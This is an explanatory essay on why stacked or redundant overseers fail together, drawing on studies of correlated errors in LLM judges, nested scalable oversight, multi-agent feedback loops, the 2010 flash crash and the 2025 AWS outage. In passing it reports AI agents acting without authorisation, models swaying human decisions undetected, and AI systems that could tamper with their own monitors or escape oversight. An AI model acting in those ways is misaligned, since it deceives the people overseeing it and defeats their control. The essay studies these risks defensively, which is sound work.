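If two of the three overseers must agree before the agent halts, false alarms fall to about 0.03%, provided the false alarms are independent. But the overseers then miss 2.8% of harmful actions if their misses are independent, and 4.2% with the shared blind spot. The part that counts the votes can fail too. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), an analysis of three AI agents that decide by majority vote, assumes that this part fails once in a thousand times, which is as often as three independent overseers would all miss the same harmful action. Two weak agents can also outvote a strong one. On one set of tasks, the analysis attributed the system's failures mainly to the two weaker agents failing together, although its cautious approximation counts every such case as outvoting the strongest.

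An overseer can also share a blind spot with the agent it checks. In the model from *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, a checker that would otherwise catch 90% of errors catches only 45% if it shares the cause of the failure half the time.

### When more guards mean less security

After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged Congress to post more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards could make the facilities less secure. He gave three reasons: common-cause failure, guards relying on one another, and operators taking more risks because they feel protected.

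A guard can also be a threat. If one guard in a thousand would help thieves, a site with ten guards has about a 1% chance of employing at least one of them, and a site with a hundred has nearly a 10% chance. Similarly, every AI overseer that can read an agent's data or change its settings gives an attacker another system to take over.

Overseers who know that others are watching may pay less attention, but their attention has to drop a lot before it cancels the benefit of adding more overseers. Three independent overseers would each have to miss about 46% of harmful actions to do as badly as one attentive overseer who misses 10%. With the shared blind spot, the figure is about 34%.

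People who supervise AI agents already rely on other checks in this way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research on experienced software developers who assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests, and who trusted an agent to follow its plan. If the test writers assume that a developer will read the code, nobody looks for errors the tests miss.

Overconfidence can do more damage. Suppose a company restricts its agents so tightly that they attempt 100 harmful actions a year, of which a single overseer misses ten. The company adds two more overseers, calculates that only one harmful action in a thousand will get through, and loosens the restrictions until the agents attempt 1,000 a year. It expects one to succeed, but with the shared blind spot about 21 do, about twice as many as before.

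In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated adding guards to a simplified security system. The results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-cause failure. A simulation can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how often it occurs at real sites.

High-reliability researchers, who study organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, are more optimistic. They reply that redundancy works where an organisation keeps its checks independent, for example by giving each one its own source of information. Sagan is closer to normal accidents theory, which holds that some complex systems will inevitably have accidents. Both sides can accept the arithmetic, but they disagree about whether organisations can keep their checks independent for years under pressure to save money. For AI overseers, researchers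 can measure independence by giving many models the same questions and counting the mistakes they share.

### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Two accurate language models will agree most of the time because both are right. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. On a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random.

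Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even independent overseers would agree on wrong answers more often than random choice predicts, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. The reason for the agreement hardly matters for oversight, because two overseers that make the same error give no more protection than one.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. It can be hard to predict which models will fail together. A model from Google and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

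Shared errors also weaken the informal protection people get from having several places to apply. Kim and colleagues simulated job markets in which each firm used a language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. When 20 firms each chose a model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants independently and at random, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable, but those whom one model misjudged had much less chance of a fair hearing elsewhere than they would have had if the firms had judged them independently.

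*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar models are after allowing for their accuracy. In a simplified version of the measure, two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. If they match on 91%, they are halfway between chance and perfect agreement, so their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. When Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared those from different developers, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

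The pattern persists in newer models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three frontier models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, by having them choose the better of two responses in 400 cases. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five smaller open-weight models. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means that the models err on exactly the same cases. Adjusting for case difficulty, as measured by the smaller models, barely changed the correlation among the frontier models, and the study did not identify the cause of that correlation.

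Using two copies of one model is riskier still. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 missions in which one agent passed its work to another and a fixed program scored the results. When the agents were copies of the same mid-sized model, both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one did. That figure would be 11% for two independent agents that each failed on a fifth of missions.

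Replacing the second agent with a different model significantly weakened the link between the two agents' failures. This suggests that sharing a model caused some of the joint failures, though the handoff itself could have caused others. Also switching vendors made no measurable further difference. A company that asks a second copy of its agent to check the first therefore gets much less protection than it would estimate by multiplying their failure rates.

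### What a panel of AI judges adds

Statisticians can convert the correlation between judges' errors into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models judged whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 2.6.

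The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Kohli calculated that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the 0.02% predicted for independent judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated. Choosing the best judge from each developer reduced the effective number of independent judges to 1.9.

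Panels of people had effective numbers of 4.0 to 5.8 across Kohli's three datasets. That comparison probably favors people, because Kohli drew the panels' answers from the same 100 annotators whose majority defined the correct answer. Several of the models also date from 2025 or earlier, though Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that newer models are no more independent.

A panel can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling products for online shops, reports that a panel of 21 judge configurations was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes but outperformed every individual judge. In Kohli's tests, the best judge usually matched or beat the panel, but Kohli needed the correct answers to identify that judge. Without those answers, an owner might reasonably prefer a panel to guessing which judge is best.

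Adding weaker judges that make different mistakes can also help. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier models and those of small open-weight models. Adding five small models to six frontier ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. However, this mixed panel was right on 91.5% of the 400 general cases, compared with 93.3% for a panel of just GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On 300 safety cases, the mixed panel did better than those three models, scoring 71.3% to their 68.0%. More independent information does not guarantee a better majority vote, because the weaker judges can outvote the stronger ones.

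Using different models as overseers adds little safety if they all read the same false record. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026), a study of the checks an agent must pass before it commits to an action, cites a proof that someone who sees only the overseers' reports cannot tell whether the overseers confirmed a claim independently or relied on the same source. One overseer that checks a payment against the bank's own record may therefore add more safety than five that reread the agent's log.

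An outside organisation may have different evidence and less reason to assume that all is well. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) confirms that many AI agents acted together without authorisation during tests at OpenAI in July 2026. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, another AI company noticed this before OpenAI did.

### Judges that favour similar models

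If an AI judge gives higher marks to models that resemble it, its owner will underestimate how often those models go wrong. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of the correlation arose because more accurate models were also more similar to the judges. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

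In one example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which had known answers, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

The work of Kim and colleagues suggests that this happens because a judge with no answer key uses its own answer as the standard. It therefore passes mistakes it would have made itself and fails correct answers it would have missed, which are the answers where a stronger system is better than the judge. In their tests, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones.

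Newer studies disagree about how common this favouritism is. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that seven of eight judges favoured their own answers to medical questions. Judges also ranked answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher, out of eight, than other judges ranked them, though this figure includes judges' rankings of their own answers. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found small effects in both directions. Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by 3.8% and 2.6%, while a Qwen judge was 2.8% harsher on its own.

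*Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews research warning that, in simple comparisons, a judge can appear to show favouritism when the answers it prefers are actually better. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) used human scores to adjust for real differences in quality between three models and found no detectable family preference. The safest course for an owner is to test a judge against known answers on the task it will oversee.

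### When the overseer is weaker than the system it checks

An overseer does not always need to be a leading model. In the benchmark *ReplayRCA* (2026), one AI model supervises another as it works and can intervene at checkpoints. The best supervisor achieved a net gain of 29.1 points, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open-weight model, achieved 27.5, a difference that was not statistically significant. These two also wrote the most reasoning text at each checkpoint, about six to nine times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol, which takes time that may not be available in a fast-moving system.

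False alarms did little harm in that benchmark. One supervisor wrongly intervened in 8 of 25 successful runs, but the workers generally still finished their tasks. The harm from the extra interruptions in the earlier example therefore depends on what an intervention does. Halting a hospital's computers by mistake does far more harm than prompting an agent to check again.

The benchmark measures how well supervisors deal with failures, whereas *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies opponents that try to defeat the overseer. The researchers had language models play four games against one another and rated them with Elo scores, the chess rating system in which a player 400 points ahead wins about ten times out of eleven. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against an opponent 400 points stronger in general ability, with the number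 of intermediate overseers that worked best.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy through discussion | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Prevent an AI's escape in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge tossing a coin would be right half the time. Success generally fell further as the gap widened.

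Which side gained more from greater ability depended on the game. In Debate, more capable judges performed better, while the debaters' performance stayed level. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped attackers more than overseers. Stronger attackers more often produced faults that worked, but did not hide them any better.

### Chains of overseers

Intermediate overseers can reduce the capability gap between overseer and system at each step. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still, until the chain reaches the most capable system. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step must succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances for each step.

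Suppose the target system is 800 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability, and each additional point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game for either side. The table shows the results of Engels and colleagues' formula for two such games. In one, the overseer would have a 600-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, and in the other, neither side would have an advantage.

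| Links | Success of each link, with the advantage | Success of the chain, with the advantage | Success of the chain, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 24% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 91% | 68% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 95% | 61% | Less than 0.01% |
| 20 | 96% | 46% | Almost zero |

When checking is much easier than cheating, an oversight chain works best with four links, because beyond that the gain from smaller steps no longer makes up for the extra chances to fail. Every added link makes the chain less likely to succeed if checking lacks that advantage, so designers need to find tasks that provide it before they lengthen the chain.

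Engels and colleagues tested only single links in the chain of oversight, using models prompted to act as opponents, and their formula assumes that links fail independently. If the same conditions caused every link to fail, the failures would fall in the same runs, and the chain would succeed more often than the formula predicts. But a flawed overseer could also pass its flaws to the next model it helps to align, which could make the chain succeed less often.

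They also consider what happens when people have to repeat the whole process and a single failure would mean permanent loss of control. If each round had a 5% chance of failure, the chance of still being in control would fall below half after 14 rounds.

### The last overseer

The chain in Engels and colleagues' scheme starts with an overseer that people already trust, and the scheme doesn't check whether that trust is justified. Suppose every overseer has a 1% chance of being faulty, and the overseer directly above it, if there is one, detects nine faults in ten. In a chain of three, the lower two each have a 0.1% chance of an undetected fault, but the top one has a 1% chance. Adding a fourth overseer would lower the third's chance to 0.1%, but the fourth's would be 1%.

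How much harm a fault in the top overseer can do depends on its powers. If it can only raise an alarm, a fault does harm only when something below it also goes wrong. If it can rewrite the limits of every overseer below it, one fault can spread through the entire chain. The policy layer of Beer's viable system model has similarly broad power, since it can set the direction of a whole organisation.

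Proposals for AI guardians have to specify where the chain of overseers ends. Two overseers could check each other, but a shared fault could disable both. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a similar circular problem. If AI systems help write the monitors and logging software that later oversee AI, a misbehaving system could tamper with its own supervision.

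Ending the chain with a person avoids that circle only if the person can judge independently of what the machines report. The same review cites tests by Google DeepMind in which AI models swayed human decisions undetected 35–56% of the time. A simple device such as a spending cap or a power switch cannot be persuaded, and an engineer can inspect all of it, but it enforces only the limits someone thought to set.

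## Why can machines that each work well fail together?

Machines that act on the same thing can disrupt one another even when none of them is faulty. The two showers on one hot pipe had this problem, where each valve worked properly and neither had authority over the other. Engineers have reproduced a similar problem with software agents that manage a mobile phone network.

### Two agents in one radio cell

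A base station divides its radio capacity into small units called resource blocks. In *Taming the Agentic RAN*, Natanzi and Tang (2026) used a base station with 51 blocks, shared by two services. One service carried messages that had to arrive within 18 milliseconds, and the other needed at least 8 megabits per second. Each service had a quota of blocks, and a cap limited the total.

Two agents could change these numbers every five seconds. A latency agent added two blocks to the first service's quota whenever its messages arrived late. An energy agent lowered the cap by two blocks whenever less than 72% of the permitted capacity was in use, and raised it by two when usage passed 92%. Neither agent had information about the other. The latency agent was in effect creating spare capacity, which the energy agent treated as waste and removed. With less capacity, messages slowed down again and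 the latency agent added more blocks.

Whether such a loop settles depends on its gain. Suppose the latency agent adds 1.5 blocks to its quota for each block that the energy agent cuts from the cap, and the energy agent cuts one block for each block added. The loop's gain is 1.5 × 1 = 1.5, so a cut of 2 blocks leads to a further cut of 3, then 4.5, and so on until the cap reaches a limit. With a gain of 0.5, the further cuts would be 1, 0.5 and so on, and the cap would settle 4 blocks below where it started. Each agent reduces the deviation it measures, but together they form a positive feedback loop.

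Delay makes this worse. The agents act every 5 seconds, measurement takes about 1 second, and a change takes about a quarter of a second to reach the radio. Natanzi and Tang put the total delay at about 7 seconds, so an agent takes its next step before it can measure the full effect of the last one. Their theory predicts swings of at least 4 blocks when the gain exceeds 1, though they only sketch the proof.

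The tests covered four arrangements, with five six-minute runs of each. Demand on the first service rose and fell twice in every run. The table gives the average size of the swings after the first 40 seconds, and how often each service missed its target.

| Arrangement | Swing in the cap (blocks) | Swing in the first service's quota (blocks) | First service too slow | Second service starved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
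| Fixed quotas, no agents | 0 | 0 | 82.8% | 0.6% |
| Latency agent alone | 0 | 19.0 | 81.7% | 55.0% |
| Both agents | 8.4 | 10.4 | 84.5% | 40.2% |
| Both agents with an arbiter | 0.4 | 1.4 | 92.9% | 0.3% |

The cap swung only when both agents were running. During the second rise and fall in demand, the cap moved again in three of the five runs, by 2, 2 and 6 blocks. Natanzi and Tang conclude that the swings came from the interaction between the agents.

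The experiment supports this conclusion less firmly than the table suggests. The latency agent cannot change the cap, so the cap was bound to stay fixed when that agent ran alone. The experiment needed a run with the energy agent alone, but did not include one. The second service also starved more often with the latency agent alone than with both agents, so one agent with no limit on what it could take was enough to cause that harm.

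### An arbiter with three rules

Natanzi and Tang then put an arbiter between the agents and the network. Agents had to submit each change as a proposal, and the arbiter accepted it only if it met three conditions:

- The quotas must fit under the cap, the cap must not exceed 51 blocks, and the first service must keep a minimum quota.
- Nobody has changed the same number in the last 8 seconds.
- The change is at least one block.

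If proposals conflicted, the arbiter gave priority to those that restored the first service's speed, then to those that helped the second service, and then to those that saved energy. The 8-second wait is longer than the loop's 7-second delay, so agents should always work from readings that include the previous change. The arbiter needs no information about how an agent reaches its decisions.

With the arbiter, swings in the cap fell from 8.4 blocks to 0.4. Starvation of the second service fell to 0.3%, from 40% with both agents and 55% with the latency agent alone. The arbiter rejected 548 proposals, 537 of them because the quotas would have exceeded the cap. It rejected the other 11 for breaking the rule about waiting, and none for being too small, because the agents always moved in steps of two. The experiment is therefore much better evidence for a shared budget than for a compulsory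 wait.

The first service gained nothing, and its messages were late in 92.9% of measurements, the worst result of the four. Much of this was due to the simulated radio link, which usually took longer than 18 milliseconds whatever the agents did. But when Natanzi and Tang fixed the quotas and cap at the values the arbiter had settled on, messages were late in only 87.0% of measurements, and they could not fully explain the difference. They suggest letting an agent propose a larger quota and a higher cap together, which the arbiter does not yet allow.

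Fixed quotas without any agents protected the second service almost as well and served the first one better. The arbiter mainly repaired damage the agents had caused, although it also settled on a cap of about 44 blocks instead of 48, which might save some energy.

The agents followed simple rules, and the test covered a single cell with only five runs per arrangement. Natanzi and Tang chose simple agents so that nobody could attribute the swings to an agent's complicated reasoning. They expect the arbiter to work equally well with agents based on language models but have not tested this.

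### How many connections can a system have?

Two agents can form only one loop, but a hundred can form thousands. Ecologists face the same problem with species that eat one another or compete for food. *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* (Thorne, 2026) traces their debate about stability to Robert MacArthur, who observed in 1955 that food webs with more alternative routes for energy were more stable. On that view, a large network should absorb the loss of a species because the others have more ways to adjust.

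In 1970 Gardner and Ashby, the same Ashby who built the homeostat, simulated small random networks and found that they became unstable as the number of connections grew. Robert May turned this into a formula in 1972, in a paper that *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) calls "something of a polemic". In May's model, each part would return to normal on its own at a rate of 1. The parts also push one another up or down at random. A large network of this kind is almost certainly stable if

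σ × √(n × C) < 1

and almost certainly unstable if the left side is greater than 1. Here n is the number of parts, C is the connectance, meaning the fraction of possible links that exist, and σ is the typical strength of a link compared with a part's own tendency to recover.

Suppose the strength is 0.3 and the connectance is 0.1. With 100 parts, the left side is 0.3 × √10, or about 0.95, so the network is stable. With 150 parts, it is 0.3 × √15, or about 1.16, so the network is unstable. The limit is 111 parts. A company could test 100 connected agents successfully, add 50 identical ones and get an unstable system, even though no individual agent had changed.

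The product n × C is roughly the number of other parts that directly affect each part. In the example, the network becomes unstable when that number passes 11. A network that grew without giving any part more links would stay within the limit, although May's formula is less exact for such sparse networks. Halving the strength of the links would allow four times as many parts.

Grouping parts can also make a network more likely to be stable. May used Gardner and Ashby's results to compare two networks of 12 parts with about the same number of links. The network was almost never stable when the links were scattered at random, but it was stable 35% of the time when the links only connected parts within three separate groups of four. Simon's building with thick walls between rooms has the same advantage.

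The main objection to May's result is that real systems are not random. The simplest case has two parts that each recover at a rate of 1. If the first pushes the second with strength a and the second pushes the first with strength b, the pair is stable when a × b is less than 1. When both pushes have the same sign, the product is positive and can exceed 1. The radio agents' pushes have the same sign, because a lower cap raises the quota and a higher quota lowers the cap.

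When the two links have opposite signs, their product is negative and the pair is stable however strong the links are, provided the responses are not delayed. Predators and prey have this relationship, because more prey leads to more predators, which leads to fewer prey. An overseer and its agent can have it too, if more misconduct leads to more enforcement, which reduces misconduct.

*Stability Criteria for Complex Ecosystems* (2011), by Allesina and Tang, shows how much this matters in a large network. With a strength of 0.5 and a connectance of 0.1, a random network reaches its limit at 40 species, while a network made up entirely of predator-prey pairs reaches it at 304. But according to the published abstract, competition and mutual benefit both make networks less stable, and predator-prey networks become less stable when they have the structure of realistic food webs.

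Thorne gives a test for the stability of a particular network, rather than an average random one. He splits each pair of links into an exchange, which cannot increase the overall size of a disturbance, and an imbalance, which can. If one part pushes another with strength +0.9 and receives a push of −0.7 in return, the imbalance is half their sum, or 0.1. If the return push is +0.7 instead, the imbalance is 0.8. The network must be stable if the combined imbalance is smaller than the slowest recovery rate of any part. Suppose every part recovers at a rate of 1 and interacts with ten others, and no imbalance exceeds 0.05. The imbalances affecting any one part then total at most 0.5, which is below the recovery rate, so the network stays stable however large it grows.

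*Complexity-stability relationships in competitive disordered dynamical systems* (2024) argues that May's result does not hold for all random systems, since some become more stable as they grow or as their links strengthen. Applying any of these formulas to a network of AI agents would therefore require first measuring how the agents affect one another.

### Are some accidents unavoidable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow reached a similar concern by studying accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that two properties together make a system dangerous. The first is interactive complexity, meaning that parts affect one another in ways operators neither expect nor understand at the time. The second is tight coupling, meaning that one event follows another quickly, with no slack to recover.

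A university is complex but loosely coupled, so people usually have time to fix a mistake in the timetable. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers understand how its parts interact. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow argued that such a system will eventually have an accident that nobody foresaw, and called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system works. Extra safety devices may not help, since each adds more interactions.

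Perrow also identified a dilemma for managers of such systems. Tight coupling requires central control and rehearsed responses because there is no time to improvise, but complexity requires people close to the problem to use their own judgement. He thought that no organisation could fully do both, and recommended abandoning nuclear power.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, rejects this pessimism. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she treats accidents as failures of control, in which a system did not enforce a limit needed for safety. Designers partly choose how complex a system is and how tightly its parts are coupled, so better design can reduce the danger.

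Leveson agrees that reliable parts do not guarantee a safe system. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most probable explanation is that the lander's legs jolted as they unfolded, its sensors registered the jolt as contact with the ground, and the software switched off the engines while the craft was still about 40 metres up. The sensors and software behaved as their designers had specified, but there was no rule against treating that early signal as a landing.

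In her method, analysts take each command a controller can give and ask whether it would be dangerous to omit it, give it in the wrong conditions, give it too early or too late, or continue it for the wrong length of time. In the radio cell, lowering the cap is harmful when the quotas already fill it, and the arbiter's budget rule prevents that.

Perrow and Leveson disagree mainly about whether designers can find dangerous interactions in time. Leveson's account is easy to fit to an accident afterward, because someone can nearly always name the missing rule. Perrow's theory is also hard to test, because it does not predict how often normal accidents should happen, so a decade without one does not disprove it. The disagreement matters in practice when analysts have searched a system and found nothing wrong, because Perrow's argument is a reason to add slack anyway.

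### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and then largely recovered within minutes. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) puts the loss at about $1 trillion in 15 minutes.

The official inquiry traced the crash to one firm's attempt to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4 billion. The firm's program aimed to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume, regardless of price or time (inquiry report, quoted in Drum, 2010).

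High volume usually means there are plenty of buyers, but on that afternoon fast trading programs were quickly reselling contracts to one another, which the report called "hot-potato" trading. Suppose the selling program sells 1,000 contracts and the fast traders pass each one on five more times. This adds 6,000 to the volume, so the selling program sells another 540. If the fast traders passed each contract on more than about ten times, the sales would keep growing even without any other trading. The selling program and the fast traders would each be following their own rules correctly, but the loop they formed together would have a gain above 1.

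The large order was not the only cause of the crash. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. Firms that were selling to reduce their holdings, rather than trading back and forth, sold a net total of about 80,000. According to Hammond and colleagues, later research concluded that high-frequency trading contributed to the crash but did not cause it. The inquiry found no market manipulation, but American authorities later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing deceptive orders that they said had contributed to the crash.

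The fall in E-Mini contracts ended with an automatic pause. Duffy (2010), testifying to the Senate for the exchange operator CME Group, described a drop of 12.75 points, more than 1% of the index, in about half a second. The gap between the best buying and selling prices briefly widened from 0.25 points to 6.5. This triggered the exchange's stop logic at 2:45:28, which paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned and prices began to rise.

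CME had designed the pause to interrupt chains of stop-loss orders, which sell automatically when the price falls to a chosen level. Each such sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. According to FIA, a futures industry association, traders can submit new orders during the pause, and the exchange then matches them against the waiting sell orders. The pause therefore stops new price falls from triggering sales while giving buyers time to respond. It lasts only five seconds, but that is a long time for trading programs.

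The evidence that the pause helped is good but comes from a single event. CME Group (2010) is not a neutral source, since it credits its own pause with the recovery, but slides from the American securities regulator (SEC, 2010) also date the rebound from that moment. The large selling program kept running until 2:51, after prices had started to rise, so the recovery did not depend on switching it off.

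The pause did not protect connected markets. At about 2:45, buyers began to disappear from the markets for individual shares, and exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. Regulators responded with a trial rule that halted trading in an S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved 10% or more within five minutes. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee judged that the five-second pause had worked well, but warned that it might be too short when major news was moving the market.

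### How Amazon's automation deleted an address

In October 2025 an automated system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, disrupted services for more than 14 hours. Heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) reports that one of them, the messaging app Signal, was unavailable for hours. AWS gives its own account of what went wrong in *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025).

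DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. To reach it, a computer looks up DynamoDB's name in the domain name system, a directory that returns the numerical addresses of machines that can respond. One program, the Planner, regularly wrote new plans for which addresses to list. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, applied the plans. The copies ran independently in different locations so that one could continue if another failed.

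Each Enactor checked once, before applying a plan, that the plan was newer than the one in use. On the night of 19 October, one Enactor passed this check and then suffered unusual delays. Meanwhile, a second Enactor applied a much newer plan and began to delete old ones. The first Enactor, whose check was now out of date, then overwrote the new plan with its old one. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted that old plan, which removed every address for the database. This left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair, and engineers had to fix it by hand.

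AWS calls the cause a latent race condition, meaning a hidden fault that appears only when events happen in a particular order. Each Enactor followed its instructions. Running three of them protected the service if one stopped, but also let one undo another's work. Engineers using Leveson's method might have caught this by asking what would happen if an Enactor applied a plan too late. Perrow could reply that a system with so many possible delays and sequences will contain dangerous ones that nobody thinks to examine.

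Restoring the addresses took a little over two and a half hours, but other machines then began having problems. The system that manages AWS's physical servers must regularly renew an agreement, called a lease, with each server. Many leases had expired during the outage. When the system tried to renew them all, the renewals timed out before it could finish, and each failure added another attempt to the queue.

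AWS calls this "congestive collapse". Suppose the manager can handle 100 requests a minute and each request expires after ten minutes. If 5,000 servers send requests at once, the manager handles 1,000 in time. The other 4,000 servers send new requests, but their expired ones stay in the queue. The manager still handles 100 requests a minute, but it is now working through the expired ones. Engineers ended the real collapse by limiting new work and restarting some of the machines to clear their queues.

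A third problem arose in the automatic health checks, which remove broken equipment from service. The checks tested new machines before the machines' network connections were ready, removed them as faulty, and returned them to service when they passed the next test. These repeated changes overloaded the checking system, which then removed more working capacity. Engineers fixed the resulting connection errors by switching off the automatic removals.

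AWS disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide while it worked on the fault. It also announced that it would limit how much capacity one load balancer (a machine that distributes traffic) can remove after failed checks, and would slow the intake of new work as a queue grows. These changes loosen the coupling, as Perrow would advise, by setting explicit limits on control, as Leveson would advise.

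### The rule that keeps the internet from collapsing

The early internet had a similar collapse in October 1986. The data rate between two sites about 400 yards apart in Berkeley, California, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Computers that received no confirmation in time sent their data again, and the extra copies filled the links.

In 1988, Van Jacobson published a solution that changed how each computer behaves and required no central controller. Data travels in packets, and each sender limits how many it has in transit. In the standard version, the sender raises its limit by one packet for each round trip in which everything arrives. When a packet is lost, usually because a link is full, the sender halves its limit.

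Suppose two senders share a link that can carry 100 packets per round trip, and one is sending 80 and the other 20. The link overflows and both halve their limits, to 40 and 10. Over the next 25 round trips each adds 25 packets, which brings them to 65 and 35. After another overflow and another 25 round trips, they reach 57.5 and 42.5. The gap has shrunk from 60 to 30 to 15, and it halves again with each overflow, although neither sender has any information about the other.

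The result depends on halving, because the gap would stay at 60 if each sender cut the same number of packets after a loss. In 1989 Dah-Ming Chiu and Raj Jain showed that steady increases combined with proportional cuts lead senders in a simple model towards equal shares of a fully used link.

The rule also accounts for delay. A sender normally changes its limit only once per round trip, so feedback from one change arrives before it makes the next. If packets keep failing to arrive, it waits longer before each retry, which reduces the load when the network is most congested. Sending rates keep climbing and halving, but the swings stay bounded.

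Versions of this approach have prevented a general collapse since the late 1980s, even as the internet has grown enormously. It has worked partly because makers of operating systems built it in and most users never change it. A sender that does not slow down takes capacity from those that do, and even well-meant variations can have this effect. The first version of BBR, a method that Google introduced in 2016, could take much more than an equal share of a link when competing with senders that used older methods.

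### What this means for AI agents

Hammond and colleagues point out that companies usually build and test AI systems one at a time, although the systems will increasingly interact. They argue that researchers should study how groups of agents change over time, not only the equilibria, where no agent would benefit from changing its behaviour. A group might never reach an equilibrium, or might leave it after a small disturbance.

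Learning makes joint failure more likely. In Q-learning, an agent keeps a score for each action and updates it from experience. A single agent using this method in a fixed environment will find the best policy under modest conditions. When several agents learn at once, each changes the environment of the others, and their behavior can cycle as they adapt to one another. In one study, automated bidders cycled this way in a type of auction designed so that each bidder does best by bidding what an item is worth to it. Their bids never settled at that value.

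Learning agents in small mathematical games can also behave chaotically, and chaos can become normal as the number of agents grows. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no such behaviour in leading AI systems. Most of the theory and experiments they review concern simple agents in abstract games, so the case for expecting chaos among modern AI agents is still weak. The case for harmful feedback loops is stronger, because simple trading and network programs have already produced them.

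Speed and similarity could make those loops more dangerous. Competition encourages firms to use agents that act faster than their supervisors can, so a harmful loop may cause damage before anyone intervenes. If a vast number of apparently separate agents run on a few leading models, they may all respond to a signal in the same way at the same time.

In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) identify herding as one risk in an electricity grid where AI agents trade power. For example, if 100,000 homes had agents that started charging a 5-kilowatt battery whenever the price fell below the same level, demand could rise by 500 megawatts at once. The study develops scenarios but does not estimate how likely they are.

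Hammond and colleagues suggest safeguards that regulators could require in critical systems. Operators could pause interactions or return agents to an earlier strategy when behaviour crosses a threshold. They could also limit how many agents interact, how often the agents learn and how large each update is, or control whether different models update at the same time.

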